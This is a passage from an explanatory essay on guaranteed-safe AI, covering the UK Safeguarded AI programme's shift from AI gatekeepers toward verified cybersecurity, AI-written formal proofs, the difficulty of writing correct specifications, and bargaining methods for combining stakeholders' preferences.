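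| Stabilising the climate | "Health of the ecosystem" |

Of these specifications, only the one for household robots contains the word "harm", requiring that no harm comes to humans. But the specifications for DNA, medicine and climate contain terms about as hard to define. In general, the more an application affects people's lives, the more its specification depends on such terms.

The old software is an exception, because its specification doesn't concern welfare but still contains a difficult term, "bug". A bug is a difference between what a program does and what somebody intended it to do. If a payroll program has rounded wages down for twenty years, you can't tell from the code whether anyone wanted that. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest working out the specification interactively with the software's stakeholders.

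The driving example also leaves some of the difficulty to the world model, which is supposed to include models of people's preferences and objectives. The rules might be as simple as a minimum distance, but the engineers would still have to decide what a preference is and how to represent it.

These are short sketches, and an engineer could replace some of the vague terms. A household robot could follow a rule about distance and speed, like the warehouse one, but then it could not help someone out of bed. Dalrymple and colleagues also list easier tasks that don't need a complex specification, such as preventing anyone from logging into a computer without the right credentials, preventing a DNA synthesiser from making certain pathogens, and making AI hardware work only in one area or for a limited time. They think such partial successes would be useful even if the most ambitious proposals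 proved infeasible.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million to put these ideas into practice. Under its original thesis, published in early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which checks the AI's output before it can affect the world.

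The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and specifications, machine learning, and applications. It offered £5.4 million to teams that would gather requirements and data and set benchmarks in areas where software controls physical processes (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*, 2024 funding notice). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. For the machine-learning part, ARIA planned to give one non-profit organisation an £18 million grant, and took applications until 1 October 2025.

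ARIA never awarded the grant. In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because many of the capabilities it was supposed to develop would probably arrive anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no applicant, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

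The programme then cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. That work was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general chat interface. It rested partly on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which the programme concluded AI progress had disproved. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

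In the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann says the programme changed course because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme therefore put the £18 million into the tools and turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The precedent was HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, had by then become ARIA's chief executive.

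Ammann's call for proposals, also from May 2026, gives an example of the kind of specification the programme now wants, for software that manages a private network built on the encryption protocol WireGuard. Only authenticated and authorised devices may learn about or reach one another, and this must remain true when someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws access. An attacker might take over a legitimate device and try to reach others from it, or try to keep using withdrawn access. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the system identifies devices correctly.

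Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and everyone then reviews the results and chooses the next target. According to the call, attackers are needed because a specification may be incomplete and may rest on assumptions that fail in practice. The programme's latest awards, made after Ammann took over, give £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

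### Two ways to read the change

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can argue from this history that narrow specifications work. The programme focused on areas where engineers can already state useful properties, and its results could protect power grids and hospitals without anyone defining harm. If the work on containing AI agents succeeds, it would also apply to the kind of system that worries the critics.

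A critic can reply that the programme dropped the contested concepts. Dalrymple's 2022 conjecture was about features that would make humanity's survival highly probable, while a sample target in 2026 is a server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log into remote machines. The call also covers only "pure cyber", attacks that consist only of sending data to a computer. It excludes social engineering, such as talking an employee into giving away a password, which is an ordinary example of manipulation. The call estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

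Nobody in charge attributed the change to difficulty in writing specifications, so it is not evidence that concepts such as harm were too hard to specify. But a verified network would not be evidence that anyone can specify manipulation, either. The programme still aims to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and Ammann wants its modelling language to express limits on harm relative to a do-nothing counterfactual. Success there would be better evidence that the approach can handle disputed concepts.

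### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the work required to write proofs severely limited what engineers could verify. The proof of seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI has greatly reduced this work. The call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, in which general-purpose language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

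Much larger projects followed in 2026. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), Kohli and Chaudhuri report that AI agents wrote over three million lines of proof in Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

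Wayne (2026) notes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that to verify a property, "we need to have a property to verify". A small program can check a proof that an AI wrote, but no program can check in the same way that the specification is what people wanted. Suppose testing leaves a 10% chance that a program violates its specification, and there is a 5% chance that the specification allows something dangerous. A proof eliminates the first risk but not the second. Ammann therefore expects attention to shift to specifications and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* that these are already the bottleneck.

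A specification can look right to experts and still be wrong. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification with two conditions:

- Every element of the result appears in both lists.
- The result contains no duplicates.

Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required the result to include every element found in both lists. A correct proof that the faulty program met the original specification would have been nearly worthless.

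Lahiri describes an automatic test that finds such gaps. It takes an example with a known answer, changes the answer and checks whether the specification rejects the changed version. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3]. The original specification rejects the wrong answers [2, 4] and [2, 2], but accepts [2] and the empty list. A second test checks that the specification accepts the right answers.

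A conservative specification may be designed to fail the second test. The first test could still help people find gaps in it if they can supply examples of dangerous behaviour, which is much easier for collisions than for manipulation.

The examples have to come from people because, as Lahiri writes, only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Keles argues that, for software in general, correctness is harder to define the closer a component is to its users. A database's job can be defined mathematically, but a user interface is more like a car seat, which has guidelines and tastes but no formula. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't change this, so it will probably help databases and kernels much more than chatbots.

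### Asking the people affected

One way to find out what people want is to ask them about specific cases. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ and prompts the user to pick the right result. For example, if the task is to find the elements shared by the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, some programs return 2 and others return 2, 2. The user's answer eliminates one group of programs and becomes a permanent test. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with the tool.

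A safety specification affects more people than the engineer who writes it. The 2024 paper states that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. The programme that Ammann went on to lead invited economists, lawyers and social and political scientists to work on how people could govern such systems through representative decision-making. The 2026 thesis adds tools that would help people express goals they find hard to put into words, or that several groups understand only in part.

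Once people have stated their preferences, somebody has to combine them. Ammann is interested in mathematical bargaining solutions. The best known, John Nash's, chooses the agreement that maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose the warehouse owner and the workers must agree on a speed limit for the robots of s metres per second, where s is between 0 and 2. A limit is worth 10s to the owner, because faster robots deliver more boxes. It is worth 8 − 4s to the workers, who are glad to do less lifting but face more danger from faster robots.

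If no agreement means no robots, and both sides value that outcome at 0, the product is 10s × (8 − 4s), which is highest at a limit of 1 metre per second. But if the robots already run at 1.5 metres per second and would carry on without an agreement, the owner loses from any lower limit and the workers lose from any higher one, so the limit stays at 1.5. The result depends on a baseline, as definitions of harm do.

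Ammann hopes for specifications close to what the affected public "would endorse on reflection". This resembles the ideal of coherent extrapolated volition, which Dalrymple had hoped to avoid specifying. But what people would endorse on reflection is much easier to approximate for one speed limit than for everything they value. The workers can also try a speed limit for a week and change their minds. Asking people which kinds of persuasion they would accept is harder, especially if an AI system helps them work out the answer, because its suggestions might persuade them too.
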